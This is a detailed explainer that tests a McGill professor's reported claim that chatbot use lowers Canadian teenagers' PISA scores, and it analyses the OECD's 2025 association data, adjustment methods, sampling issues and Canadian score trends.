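# Chatbot Use and Test Scores among Canadian Teenagers: The McGill Claim of October 2026

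## What the McGill professor published and how it was reported

AI chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and write text in conversation. They became available to the public in late 2022. Singh (2026), in *AI helps students with work, but more use doesn't mean better scores*, reported that by 2025 a majority of 15-year-olds used them for schoolwork in most countries that took part in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, runs PISA, which tests science, reading and mathematics. In the 2025 round, the OECD asked students for the first time how often they use chatbots. The results, published on 8 September 2026, showed that students who used chatbots heavily for schoolwork tended to have lower scores.

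Six weeks later, on 22 October, the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup published *AI chatbots hurt Canadian teens' education, says McGill prof* (2026). In a one-line summary, the site wrote that a "new study" had shown that "increased reliance on AI is causing teens to score worse on academic tests".

The professor is very probably Adam Kenneth Dubé, who studies learning and technology at McGill University in Montreal. The "new study" is most likely the OECD's PISA report, which Dubé interpreted for a general audience. Both conclusions are inferences from what Dubé published that autumn. There is no sign that Dubé ran a new analysis of Canadian test scores.

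### Dubé's article in The Conversation

The Conversation is a news site where academics write for the public, and it lets other outlets republish its articles. Tolerance.ca's *Les chatbots basés sur l’IA nuisent à l’apprentissage des adolescents* (2026) reproduces the headline, byline and introductory lines of the French version, dated 5 November. The full title translates roughly as "AI chatbots harm teenagers' learning, and Canada must act". The introductory lines say that, according to data, daily use of AI sets teenagers back in their learning instead of helping, and that governments should regulate without delay.

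The article closely matches MobileSyrup's story. Both involve a McGill professor and Canadian teenagers, and the French verb *nuire* means to harm or hurt, the verb in MobileSyrup's headline. But the French version came out two weeks after the story. If MobileSyrup was reporting this article, it must have worked from an earlier English version, whose title and date are unconfirmed.

L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Toronto, carried the opening paragraphs of Dubé's article. Dubé begins with the 18 billion US dollar settlement that Meta reached in August 2026 over harm to teenagers, and the social media law that the Canadian government announced in June. Dubé then argues that people should worry about chatbots' effect on learning as well as on safety. For the effect on learning, Dubé cites "recent data" from standardised assessments around the world.

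That description fits PISA 2025 very well. PISA is a global standardised assessment, its results were new, and "daily use" corresponds to one of the answers students could give about chatbots. The opening mentions no experiment or survey of Dubé's own. Dubé does research AI, but Children and Screens, an organisation that interviewed Dubé for its podcast, describes that research as concerning how young people and educators view the technology, which is separate from test scores.

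"New study" is fair if it means the OECD's report, whose data cover 91 countries and economies, including Canada. But a headline about a McGill professor and Canadian teenagers can mislead readers into thinking that the professor conducted the study or that it was specifically about Canadians.

Dubé's title and introductory lines are also bolder than the article's opening. The title states without qualification that chatbots harm learning, while the opening says recent data "suggest" that there is reason for concern. Editors at news sites often write titles and introductory lines, so Dubé may not be responsible for the difference. Still, the causal claim accompanied the French article too, and MobileSyrup may well have found it in the English one.

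### Dubé's earlier case against chatbots in education

Dubé is an associate professor of learning sciences and, according to McGill University's *Experts* (2026), specialises in cognitive development and learning technologies. Dubé directs the Technology, Learning, & Cognition Lab, and the profile on its site, *Adam Dubé*, lists a leadership role in McGill's Collaborative for AI & Society. The Conversation asks its authors to disclose funding and relevant interests, but it is unclear what Dubé declared for this article.

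Dubé's position predates the PISA results. In an essay in *In Education* dated 27 March, Dubé (2026) had already described generative AI products as "currently making education worse" and called for regulation. (Generative AI systems, which include chatbots, produce text, images or other content.) The essay makes two main arguments about learning, which are best considered separately because better technology would affect them differently.

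One is that students build a skill such as writing by practising it, including the slow parts. A program that brainstorms, outlines and drafts will improve the assignment, but it probably takes away the practice that would have built the skill. Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool "cognitive offloading." Some researchers have tried to prevent the loss of practice by building chatbots that suggest study strategies and prompt students to stop and reflect. Dubé replies that students stop using the better strategies when researchers take the chatbot away.

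Dubé's other argument is that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and learners are by definition badly placed to notice. Dubé asked ChatGPT to write a paragraph equating two unrelated theories of learning and to rate its confidence in each sentence. It gave every sentence a rating above 90%, though all of them were absurd. Dubé doesn't think teaching students to check other sources is enough, since people tend to stop checking when it becomes laborious.

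The argument from errors is more dated. The essay cites a rise in error rates from 16% to 48% as systems grew more powerful. These match figures OpenAI published in April 2025 for a few of its models on a single test of questions about people. They are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026, though the students who sat PISA 2025 were using systems of roughly that generation or older. More accurate chatbots would weaken the argument from errors but not the argument from practice. They might even strengthen the argument from practice, because students have less reason to do the work themselves when a chatbot reliably does it well.

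In the March essay, Dubé praises AI systems that draft lesson plans for teachers and curriculum materials for remote Indigenous communities. In *A safe AI strategy for Canadian youth should include age-associated risks*, an article of June 2026, Dubé accepts that a chatbot could serve as a tutor if it gave feedback, guided practice and explanations, and left the student some productive struggle. Dubé argues that current products require students to know what to ask for, but students are not teachers and do not know how to structure a lesson. *Experts Warn AI Homework Risks Student Learning And Creativity*, a later summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, also attributes to Dubé the concern that chatbots reduce complicated subjects to short bullet points, and that students come away believing they understand more than they do.

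Dubé may still have read the PISA results correctly. A researcher who expected chatbots to harm learning had some reason to feel confirmed by lower scores among heavy users. But the conclusion rests partly on that expectation. Someone without it would have several other explanations to consider. Whether the scores can be used to distinguish between these explanations depends on how PISA produces the scores.

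### How PISA works

The OECD has usually held PISA every three years, although the pandemic delayed the 2021 round to 2022. Each country samples schools, then students within them. The students are between 15 years and three months and 16 years and two months old and have completed at least six years of formal schooling. In 2025, more than 760,000 students took part, representing about 33 million. Every round tests a new set of students, so PISA can track countries over time but not individual students.

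Each round covers all three subjects but focuses on one. In 2025 the focus was science, so most of the published comparisons between chatbot users and non-users use science scores.

Students also fill in a questionnaire about their homes, schools and habits. The 2025 version asked how often they used chatbots for four purposes: summarising a text they had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic, drafting a written assignment, and using AI "to help me learn". The possible answers ranged from never or almost never to every day or almost every day. Nobody checked the students' answers against records of what they typed. The last use is also vague, since it could cover both a student who asks for practice questions and one who asks for the answers and considers that learning.

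PISA reports results in points on its own scale. When the OECD set up the scale, it fixed the average across its member countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, which put about two thirds of students between 400 and 600. The average is still close to 500. Unlike a centimetre, a point has meaning only as a way to compare students with one another.

Because points are hard to picture, reports often convert them into years of schooling. *What AI is doing to how children learn*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the usual convention that a typical 15-year-old gains about 20 points over a school year. In the best-known chatbot result, students who never or almost never use a chatbot to draft assignments scored 509 in science, while those who do so almost every day scored 481. At 20 points a year, that 28-point gap equals 1.4 years of schooling, which the newspaper rounds to a year and a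 half.

The conversion from points to years of schooling is rough. Students progress at different speeds in different countries and subjects, and the OECD has changed its own estimate. Its reports on the 2015 round treated about 30 points as a year, which would make the 28-point difference slightly less than one year. The phrase "a year and a half of schooling" also makes the difference sound like lost time. PISA measured a difference between two groups of students on one occasion, and converting it to years doesn't show when it arose or whether it existed before the students had heard of ChatGPT.

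### Comparing students from similar homes

Children from better-off families score higher on average in practically every school system. If they also use chatbots more, or less, than other children, a simple comparison of users with non-users will partly compare rich with poor. The OECD therefore applies a socio-economic adjustment, a statistical correction that compares students of similar family background. The adjustment uses PISA's index of economic, social and cultural status, which combines parents' education and occupations with what the family has at home, such as books and a place to study.

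An invented example shows what the adjustment does. Suppose students from well-off homes score 520, all others score 480, and chatbot use has no effect on scores. If 60% of non-users but only 40% of daily users come from well-off homes, non-users will average 504 and daily users 496. This 8-point gap disappears when well-off users are compared only with well-off non-users, and other users only with other non-users.

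According to Hindustan Times, the scores of 509 and 481 already include this correction. So family background, at least as the index measures it, does not explain the 28-point difference. The index does not include how well a student was doing in science before chatbots existed or how much the student likes school, so the scores are not corrected for either.

### Association and cause

Two things are associated when they vary together, whether or not one causes the other. For example, people who have taken cough medicine today cough more, on average, than people who have not. That association is real, but the medicine did not cause the coughing. Colds made people cough, and they took the medicine because they were coughing.

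The claim that chatbot use lowered test scores means that the same teenagers would have scored higher if they had used chatbots less. PISA recorded the scores of different teenagers with different habits, so it did not observe how the same teenagers would have scored with less chatbot use.

The OECD's wording describes only an association. Its *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), which introduces a video with Andreas Schleicher, the head of the PISA programme, states that higher-performing students "tend to be those who do not use artificial intelligence". This pattern could arise because students who are already struggling are more likely to turn to AI.

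News outlets varied in how far they went beyond this. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) said the technology "could be hurting" children's learning, which is a fair hedge. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, an article for the American magazine Fortune, paired the two facts in the headline and added that students who use AI once or twice a week perform about as well as non-users. But the title Fortune gave the same web page for browsers and search engines begins "AI is hurting student test scores". *L’Australia frena sull’IA a scuola, l’allarme sull’apprendimento* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Avvenire, was the most careful. It appeared five days before MobileSyrup's story and explained that the data show a link but cannot establish cause and effect.

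By that standard, the PISA data don't justify the word "causing". MobileSyrup's headline is easier to defend than its summary line. The headline reports that a professor considers chatbots harmful, which Dubé does, but the summary line presents the harm as something a study has shown.

The phrase "increased reliance" suggests that teenagers' scores dropped as they used chatbots more, or at least that each higher level of use goes with a lower score. PISA asked each student about chatbots only once, so it did not measure whether anyone's use increased. Scores also do not fall with each higher level of use. In all four uses, students who use a chatbot once or twice a year score below those who use one every week. Dubé's French introductory lines are more precise on this point because they refer only to daily use.

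## How test scores vary with chatbot use in PISA 2025

News outlets most often quoted the scores of 509 and 481 points, which come from one of four questions that the OECD asked about chatbots. The gaps for the other three questions were 31, 19 and 5 points. How much lower chatbot users scored therefore depends on what they used the chatbot for and which users one compares.

### What the OECD asked and how students answered

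For each of the four uses (summarising a set text, preliminary research, drafting assignments and "to help me learn"), students chose one of five answers. These were never or hardly ever, once or twice a year, once or twice a month, once or twice a week, and daily or almost daily. The answers are unevenly spaced. A student who opens ChatGPT three times a week has no answer that fits, and one who relies on it only before exams has to average over the year.

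The survey included more than 760,000 students, so chance in which students were selected has little effect on the international averages. However, a large sample does not correct for students who misremember their chatbot use or prefer not to admit it.

Across OECD countries, an average of 45.5% of students used a chatbot "to help me learn", the catch-all option, at least once or twice a week, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. The shares for the three specific tasks were close to 30%. Hindustan Times reported that about one student in nine used a chatbot almost every day for each specific task, and one in five did so "to help me learn".

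Only 14% of students never used a chatbot for any of the four purposes, but far more never used one for a particular purpose. In Scotland, 62% of pupils never or almost never drafted assignments with a chatbot, but only 32% avoided chatbots for all schoolwork, so at least 30% wrote their own drafts but used a chatbot for something else. The score of 509 is for students who don't draft with chatbots, many of whom use them in other ways. The Star introduced that score by stating that students who do not use chatbots for schoolwork outperform those who do, which suggests a much smaller group.

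Chatbot use also differs widely between countries. Schleicher (2026) reports in *Insights and Interpretations* that 52% of students in Viet Nam draft with a chatbot at least weekly, as do over 40% in nine other places, including Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. In 20 countries and economies, more than half of students draft with one no more than twice a year, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

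### Scores of non-users and daily users

The table below compares students at the two ends of the answer scale. Hindustan Times reported the science scores, which are OECD averages after the socio-economic adjustment. The shares of weekly users come from the Scottish Government.

| Use of chatbot | Students who do this at least weekly | Score, never or almost never | Score, every day or almost every day | Difference |
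|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a set text | 29.7% | 508 | 477 | −31 |
| Drafting assignments | 28.8% | 509 | 481 | −28 |
| Preliminary research | 31.2% | 505 | 486 | −19 |
| "To help me learn" | 45.5% | 499 | 494 | −5 |

Hindustan Times suggests that the gaps follow how much of the student's own work the chatbot takes over. Reading a text and writing an essay are the assignment itself, while looking something up is only a step towards it. One would expect this order if Dubé is right about lost practice. The evidence is thin, though, because summarising and drafting differ by only 3 points and "to help me learn" could mean many things. The questions also cover schoolwork in every subject, but the scores are for science. A student who has a chatbot write history essays loses practice in writing them, which would affect a science score only indirectly, perhaps through weaker reading.

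To make the adjustment, the OECD used regression, a method that finds the equation that best predicts students' scores from other facts about them. In its simplest form, the equation is:

predicted score = a + b × s

Here s is the student's value on the index of economic, social and cultural status, b is the number of points associated with a one-unit increase in the index, and a is a starting value that differs between the five answers about chatbot use. Using the same s for all five groups gives their expected scores at the same status, so the gap between any two groups is the difference between their values of a.

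Students themselves supply the information for the index. For example, the US version of the questionnaire asks them how many cars and bathrooms their family has (National Center for Education Statistics, *PISA 2025 Questionnaire*, 2023).

The OECD ran a separate regression for each of the four uses. The drafting scores therefore do not account for whether a student also summarises texts with a chatbot, as many daily drafters probably do. The gaps of 31, 28 and 19 points come largely from the same students, so they cannot be added together, and they do not show whether drafting matters more than summarising.

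The adjustment reversed the gap for "to help me learn". Daily users scored higher than non-users before it, by 493 points to 489, and lower afterwards, by 494 to 499. Frequent users tend to come from better-off homes, and students who never use chatbots for schoolwork tend to come from poorer ones, so family advantage had been hiding a small deficit among the daily users. If the same holds for drafting, which seems likely, the unadjusted gap was smaller than 28 points, and differences between rich and poor students were narrowing it rather than causing it.

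### How large is a 28-point gap?

If 20 points equal one school year, a conversion that Schleicher also uses, the gap is 1.4 years for drafting, about one and a half years for summarising, just under one year for research and a quarter of a year for "to help me learn".

The OECD's headline figure is smaller than the one in the newspapers. According to its summary of *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, students who do not use AI for specific tasks are about 20 points, or one year, ahead of those who do. That comparison includes occasional users, whereas the newspapers' figure of 1.4 years compares non-users only with the one student in nine who drafts with a chatbot almost daily.

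Other gaps in the same survey help show how large the drafting gap is. Advantaged students scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged ones, about three times the drafting gap. After adjustment for family background, students who believe that intelligence can grow scored 28 points higher than those who think it is fixed, the same as the drafting gap. Students whose families ask them about weekly or more what they did at school scored 26 points higher, also after adjustment. That equals 1.3 years of schooling at 20 points a year, and few people would think that being asked the question causes a gain that large.

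The two groups' scores also overlap a great deal. Suppose the scores of non-users and daily users each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, and the averages are 28 points apart. In a randomly chosen pair with one student from each group, the daily user would have the higher score about 42% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Hindustan Times wrote that, of two children with the same advantages at home, the one who hands the writing to a machine knows less science. That is true of the group averages, but it would be wrong for roughly four pairs in ten.

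A 28-point fall in a school system's average would be a national crisis, so the gap is not trivial. But it is a poor basis for predicting how an individual student will do.

### Scores do not fall steadily with use

If chatbots simply wore down students' knowledge, one would expect scores to drop a little with occasional use and further with each step up in frequency. They don't. "To help me learn" is the clearest case:

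| How often students use a chatbot "to help me learn" | Adjusted science score | Difference from non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Never or almost never | 499 | 0 |
| About once or twice a year | 482 | −17 |
| About once or twice a month | 495 | −4 |
| About once or twice a week | 501 | +2 |
| Every day or almost every day | 494 | −5 |

Students who hardly ever use chatbots score lowest. Their deficit of 17 points is more than three times that of daily users and, at 20 points a year, equals most of a school year. It is hard to see how asking a chatbot for help twice a year could lower a student's score that much, so something else about these students must account for most of the deficit. This makes it harder to assume that chatbots cause the entire deficit among daily users.

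Weekly users scored highest, but only 2 points above non-users, which is a tenth of a school year. The Star reported that weekly users outperform all their peers, including non-users. The OECD more accurately describes weekly users and non-users as having similar scores.

The OECD also found that students who used a chatbot for summarising or research between once a month and twice a week outscored both those who did so at most twice a year and those who did so almost every day. For drafting, the moderate users' advantage was smaller. Non-users generally outscored every group of users in all three tasks, unlike in the results for "to help me learn".

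Students who don't use chatbots score well, and among those who do, moderate users score highest. The OECD suggests that moderate, intentional use may go with better learning, and it found a similar curve for time spent on digital devices for learning at school. The averages would also fit another explanation, that students organised enough to do well at school are also the ones who use a chatbot regularly but not constantly.

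### Why the group scores are so high

The "to help me learn" scores are hard to reconcile with the overall average. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives an average science score of 482 across OECD countries. The lowest of the five groups also scored 482, and the other four scored 12 to 19 points higher. The average for everyone should lie between the lowest and highest groups' scores.

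About 20% of students were daily users and roughly another 25% were weekly users. If all the remaining students had been in the group that scored 482, the five groups together would have averaged about 489. If all of them had been non-users, the average would have been about 499. The true figure must lie between these, so the five groups average 7 to 17 points more than students as a whole. This discrepancy disappears if the groups are compared with the OECD average of "about 500" given by Hindustan Times.

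The adjustment is one possible cause. The OECD had to choose a level of family background at which to compare the groups, which its note on the method does not give. If that level was somewhat above average, the adjustment would raise all five scores. The unadjusted figures are weak evidence for this. The adjustment raised the non-users' score by 10 points, as expected for students from poorer homes. But it also raised the daily users' score by 1 point, when it should have lowered it because they come from better-off homes.

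The adjustment can't be the whole explanation, however. Without it, non-users still scored 489 and daily users 493, both well above the overall average of 482. For the average to be that low, the groups in between would have to be large and have unadjusted scores much lower than their adjusted ones.

The more likely cause is missing answers. Students fill in the questionnaire after a two-hour test, and those who skip questions or give up early probably have lower scores on average. Their scores count towards the average of 482, but they aren't in any of the five groups. If, for example, 15% of students left the question blank and averaged 425 points, the rest would average 492.

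Another result from the same survey supports this. The OECD also asked whether students' lessons had required them to judge the quality of AI output. Among students who never use a chatbot to help them learn, Hindustan Times gives 493 points for those who had such lessons and 497 for those who had not. Both are higher than the 489 that all the non-users scored before adjustment. An average cannot be lower than both of its parts, so some non-users must be in neither part, presumably because they did not answer the question about lessons. Those students must have scored well below 489. (This assumes that 493 and 497 are unadjusted scores, which fits the way the OECD labelled its chart.)

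Changing the list of countries could also shift an average, but not by much. Removing a country that scored 60 points below the average of 38 members would raise the average by less than 2 points.

Missing answers therefore very probably explain most of the discrepancy, and the adjustment may add a few points. Comparing 509 or 481 with a country's average score therefore can't show that daily drafters are about as good as a typical student. The gaps between groups are more reliable than the groups' average scores, but missing answers could bias them too. The true gap would be larger than the published one if the weakest chatbot users were especially likely to skip the question, and smaller if the weakest non-users were.

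### Lessons in judging AI output

About six in ten students in the survey said that their lessons had, at least sometimes, involved assessing information from a chatbot. The share ranged from 31% in some school systems to more than 80% in others.

Among students who use a chatbot almost every day to help them learn, those with such lessons scored 501 and those without scored 487, a difference equivalent to about two thirds of a school year. The Star gives the difference as 13 points, not 14, most likely because of rounding. Among weekly users, those with the lessons scored around 6 points higher than those without. Those with the lessons scored 4 points lower among students who never use chatbots, and 8 points lower among students who use one once or twice a year.

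The comparison is between students who use chatbots "to help me learn", and the OECD chapter gives no such breakdown for students who have a chatbot write their essays. It therefore doesn't support the summary under the Hindustan Times headline, which came close to concluding that the lessons protect heavy users. The summary says that scores fell where the machine wrote the essay, "unless lessons taught them to check it".

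In a footnote, the OECD adds that it found no association, on average, between science scores and lessons in assessing AI output after adjusting for the socio-economic profile of students and schools. Better-off students are more likely to have had these lessons, so the 13 points probably partly reflect family background. By contrast, lessons in judging online information in general, which about eight in ten students had had, were associated with higher scores on average and at every level of chatbot use.

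The footnote does not fully rule out the result for daily users, because it describes all students together. A benefit for daily users and a disadvantage for the others could cancel out and leave an average of zero. The unadjusted figures show this pattern. The difference among daily users after adjustment would settle the matter, but neither the OECD chapter nor the press coverage gives it. For now, the 13 points are a reason to test such lessons properly, but schools can't count on gaining 13 points by introducing them.

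### Comparing countries

The averages so far give each OECD country equal weight, so they describe a typical member country. The link between chatbot use and test scores varies widely between countries, in direction as well as size. According to Schleicher, students in New Zealand who drafted with a chatbot weekly or daily scored 36 points lower than their classmates, and the gap in Canada was 29 points. In Thailand, the weekly and daily drafters scored 24 points higher than other students, and in Macao 21 points higher.

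The OECD also combined the four questions into a single index of chatbot use and plotted each country's average on the index against its average science score. Countries where students used chatbots more tended to have lower scores, but the relationship was weak. The R² was 0.16, which means that differences in chatbot use were associated with 16% of the variation in countries' scores.

Even the 16% is difficult to interpret. The chart is not adjusted for national income, and scores could affect chatbot use rather than the reverse. The OECD suggests that weaker school systems may have adopted AI faster to make up for their problems. The pattern across countries can also differ from the pattern among students within a country. Heavy use goes with weaker results across countries, but in Macao the students who frequently use chatbots for drafting are the stronger ones.

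Changes in scores over time are a more direct check on whether growing reliance on chatbots is lowering them. Students sat the previous PISA round in 2022, before chatbots had spread. If chatbots have done great damage since then, it should show in the school systems that use them most. Of the ten systems where more than 40% of students draft with a chatbot at least weekly, nine have comparable science scores for both years in Schleicher's tables. Six gained 12 points or more: Mongolia, the Philippines, Türkiye, Thailand, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The other three, Singapore, Macao and the participating regions of Ukraine, lost 1 or 2 points, compared with a fall of 3 in the OECD average. In reading, none of the nine lost more than 9 points, while the OECD average fell by 14.

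This counts against the view that chatbots caused scores to fall, but it doesn't rule it out. Most of the six had low scores in 2022 and may have improved for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Any harm could also be hard to see in a national average. If weekly drafting with a chatbot lowered the score of every student who did it by 20 points, a country where 40% of students did so would lose 8 points on average, and better teaching or a change in who takes the test could easily offset that.

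Among the strongest school systems, chatbot use seems to have almost no relation to rank. In Japan, 39.1% of students never use a chatbot for schoolwork, the highest share in the survey, according to Hindustan Times. In Singapore, 4.4% never do. Japan scored 538 in science, 22 points below Singapore's 560. Viet Nam has nearly the same share of non-users as Singapore, 4.1%, but scored 457, which is 103 points lower than Singapore.

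Estonia and Korea also differ in chatbot use but have nearly equal scores, at 527 and 526. The OECD links the differences in use among these countries partly to government policy. Korea and Singapore have large, comprehensive programmes for digital learning, and Singapore's explicitly includes AI tools. Japan and Estonia, where students use chatbots less often, have narrower policies. Chinese Taipei has had a large-scale digital learning policy since 2021, but its students, who scored 540, use chatbots relatively little.

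## Chatbot use and test scores in Canada

Canadian 15-year-olds use chatbots for schoolwork less than average across the OECD, yet their reading and mathematics scores have fallen about as much as the OECD average since 2022. That makes it harder to blame chatbots for the decline, but the Canadian data are too weak to rule them out as a cause.

### How often Canadian students use chatbots

According to Head Topics, 38% of 15-year-olds in Canada use a chatbot to help them learn at least once a week, and 23% never or almost never use one for schoolwork. The averages across OECD countries are 46% and 14%. The aggregator presents the Canadian figures as "widespread adoption", which is fair for a technology that was less than three years old. However, it leaves out that Canadian students are more likely than the OECD average to rarely or never use a chatbot for schoolwork.

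These figures are second-hand, and the sentence that gives the 23% doesn't mention Canada, but they are plausible. The OECD publishes the same two statistics in its note on Costa Rica (50% and 10%), so Head Topics probably took its figures from a similar note on Canada. The 23% can't be the OECD average, which is 14%. Some of the difference from other countries may also come from how students answer, since the OECD warns that students in different countries may interpret the same question differently.

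Neither figure shows how many Canadian students have a chatbot draft their assignments. Across the OECD, 29% of students do so at least weekly. If Canada is below the OECD average by the same proportion as it is for using chatbots "to help me learn", its share is about 24%. Canada's share is at most 40%, because it is not among the ten school systems that Schleicher lists above that level.

The consulting firm KPMG's *Majority of students use AI but educators sound alarm* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a poll, with nearly 70% of Canadian students using generative AI for school at least a few times a week. The poll was not limited to 15-year-olds, and generative AI includes more than chatbots, so the 70% doesn't contradict the lower figure and should not be used to describe the teenagers who sat PISA.

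### The gap between Canadian users and other students

Schleicher's figure for Canada is a gap of 29 points between students who draft with a chatbot weekly or daily and those who do so less often or never. The OECD average of 28 points is the gap between students who draft with a chatbot daily and those who never do, so the two figures compare different groups.

Both changes should make the gap smaller. On average across the OECD, students who draft with a chatbot weekly score at least as well as those who do so daily, and those who do so occasionally score lower than those who never do. The average OECD gap would therefore be less than 28 points if it were calculated the Canadian way. If Schleicher's figure includes the same adjustment for family background, drafting with a chatbot is associated with a larger score deficit in Canada than in a typical OECD country.

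It is not known how far Canadian students who never draft with a chatbot outscore those who do so daily, or whether Canadian scores follow the uneven OECD pattern across the five levels of use. The single 29-point gap combines too many kinds of user to show either.

The gap allows a rough estimate of frequent drafters' scores. Canada's average in science is 510. If 24% of students draft at least weekly and score 29 points below the rest, they average about 488 and the others about 517. For any share up to 40%, the frequent drafters average between 481 and 493. The OECD average for all students is 482, so Canadians who regularly use a chatbot for drafting probably do about as well in science as the typical OECD student, or slightly better.

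### Who took the test in Canada

The Council of Ministers of Education, Canada (CMEC), which represents the provincial and territorial education ministers, runs PISA in Canada together with a federal department. *À la hauteur*, CMEC's summary of the Canadian results, reports a sample of about 24,600 students in nearly 900 schools. Most countries test between 5,250 and 7,950 students. Canada tests more because it needs reliable averages for each province, and for both English-language and French-language schools in most of them. All ten provinces took part, but the three territories did not.

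Canada's sample was large, but it missed at least one of the PISA sampling standards. Canada is one of six countries in the OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025*, along with Albania, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. The other five also missed at least one standard, and the OECD advises caution with the results of all six.

In a number of Canadian provinces, too few of the selected schools and students took part. According to CMEC's *OECD report ranks Canadian students among top performers globally in science* (2026), these provinces had to compare the schools and students who took part with those who didn't. The results were good enough for the OECD to include the Canadian data in full. CMEC still asks for careful interpretation, especially for Newfoundland and Labrador, Nova Scotia, Quebec, Ontario, Manitoba, Alberta and British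 Columbia. The three provinces it doesn't name, Prince Edward Island, New Brunswick and Saskatchewan, are home to a small minority of Canadians.

Low participation distorts an average when the missing students would have scored differently from the others. The size of the error is:

published average − true average = (1 − r) × (P − N)

Here r is the share of selected students who took the test, P is their average score, and N is the average that the missing students would have scored. If 20% of students were missing and would have averaged 40 points lower than the participants, the published average would be 8 points too high. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how the missing students would have scored. Statisticians can reduce the error by giving more weight to participants who resemble the missing students, but only on characteristics they know about.

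An error of 8 points would hardly affect Canada's standing, because 502 is well above the OECD average. But it is larger than the change in Canada's science score since 2022. Comparisons over time are safer if participation was equally poor in both rounds, because the errors cancel out. CMEC gives the same warning about the 2022 results, so part of the error probably cancels. If the share of missing students had instead risen from 20% to 25% in the invented example, the error would have grown from 8 to 10 points and hidden 2 points of decline.

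Missing students, like missing answers, can bias the measured gap between chatbot users and others. The true Canadian gap could be larger or smaller than 29 points, depending on whether the weakest users or the weakest non-users were more likely to miss the test.

### Canadian scores since 2006

Canadian students still do well by international standards. In science, 84% reach Level 2, which the OECD treats as the minimum for taking a full part in society, compared with 74% across the OECD. Only seven countries and economies scored higher. The long-term trend is downward, however. These are CMEC's averages for science:

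| Year | 2006 | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian science score | 534 | 529 | 525 | 528 | 518 | 515 | 510 |

Canada's science score fell 24 points in 19 years, equivalent to more than a year of schooling. The latest drop, from 515 to 510, is not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance in which students were tested. CMEC describes science scores as stable since 2018 in Canada as a whole and since 2022 in every province.

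Reading and mathematics scores have clearly declined. In the table below, the 2022 scores come from To Do Canada's *Canadian students performance falls yet above OECD average* and the 2025 scores come from CMEC. The OECD changes also come from CMEC, except for the 3-point fall in science, which comes from Schleicher's tables.

| Subject | Canada 2022 | Canada 2025 | Change in Canada | Change in OECD average |
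|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 515 | 510 | −5 | −3 |
| Reading | 507 | 490 | −17 | −15 |
| Mathematics | 497 | 485 | −12 | −9 |

The Peak's *The kids are not alright*, a Canadian news item on the results, reports that Canada's PISA scores in all three subjects were its lowest on record. Its claim that Canadians are declining more slowly than their peers is not true of the years since 2022, in which Canada lost slightly more than the OECD average in every subject. CMEC calls the declines similar, which is the safer description given the doubts about the sample.

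Chatbots cannot have caused the earlier part of the decline. Canadian students sat the previous test in April and May 2022, according to Education News Canada, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Canada's science score has fallen 24 points since 2006, and 19 of those points were lost by the 2022 test. Its reading score fell 13 points between 2018 and 2022. CMEC traces the fall in mathematics to 2012.

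The timing also makes the claim easier to test. No student in the 2022 round had used ChatGPT, so any effect of chatbots on the Canadian average must have appeared between 2022 and 2025. MobileSyrup's phrase about "increased reliance" causing lower scores can only apply to those three years.

Reading scores did fall faster in that period. They dropped by 17 points in three years, compared with the drop of about 10 expected at the 2018 to 2022 pace. Chatbots might account for some of the extra 7 points, particularly if students have them summarise texts instead of reading them. But the calculation assumes that the earlier causes stayed equally strong, and other influences could have grown. The Peak blames the pandemic and the popularity of short videos. The students tested in 2025 were ten or eleven when schools closed in 2020, while those tested in 2022 were thirteen or fourteen. Losing months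 of school may do more damage to reading at ten than at fourteen, or it may do less. The PISA averages can't be used to separate these possibilities.

Within Canada, mathematics scores fell significantly between 2022 and 2025 in Prince Edward Island, New Brunswick, Quebec and Ontario but held steady in the other six provinces. Students in all ten can use the same chatbots. If chatbots were the main cause, one would expect either a more even decline or much heavier chatbot use in the four provinces where scores fell. There are no published provincial figures on chatbot use to check the second possibility.

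### How much of the decline could chatbots explain?

The most damaging interpretation of the PISA data is that chatbots cause the whole score gap between users and non-users. If so, they lower the national average by the share of students affected multiplied by the points each loses.

Hindustan Times reported that about one student in nine across the OECD drafts with a chatbot almost every day. If each loses 28 points, the average falls by about 3 points (28 ÷ 9). Daily drafting is probably somewhat less common in Canada, which would reduce the loss to about 2.5 points.

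Three points would be less than a fifth of Canada's drop in reading, about a quarter of its drop in mathematics, and more than half of its 5-point drop in science, though the science drop may be due to chance. For daily drafting to explain the whole decline in reading, each student who does it would have to lose about 153 points, the equivalent of more than seven years of schooling.

However, a wider definition of who counts as a user gives a larger loss. The table shows four versions of the result, all of which assume that chatbots cause the entire gap.

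| Students assumed to be harmed | Points lost by each | Fall in Canadian average | Share of the fall in reading | Share of the fall in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily drafters, one in nine | 28 | 3 | 18% | 26% |
| Weekly or daily drafters, 24% | 29 | 7 | 41% | 58% |
| Weekly or daily drafters, 40% | 29 | 12 | 68% | 97% |
| Everyone who ever uses a chatbot for schoolwork, 77% | 20 | 15 | 91% | 128% |

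The second row is the most useful for Canada, because it uses the Canadian gap and the best available guess at the Canadian share. The third uses the highest share compatible with Schleicher's list. The last row applies the OECD's headline difference of about 20 points to all Canadians except the 23% who abstain. It is very hard to believe, because even the lightest users would have to lose that much.

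So daily drafting alone is too rare to explain much of the decline. Weekly drafting is common enough to explain a substantial part of it, but only if chatbots cause the entire 29-point gap. If they cause a quarter of it, the loss in the second row shrinks from 7 points to less than 2, which would be very hard to detect in Canadian data.

The second row also happens to match the extra 7-point drop in reading. This doesn't confirm the estimate, because anything else that got worse for students after 2022 would match equally well. The same row implies a 7-point loss in science, the subject in which the OECD measured the gap, and Canada's science score fell by 5 points.

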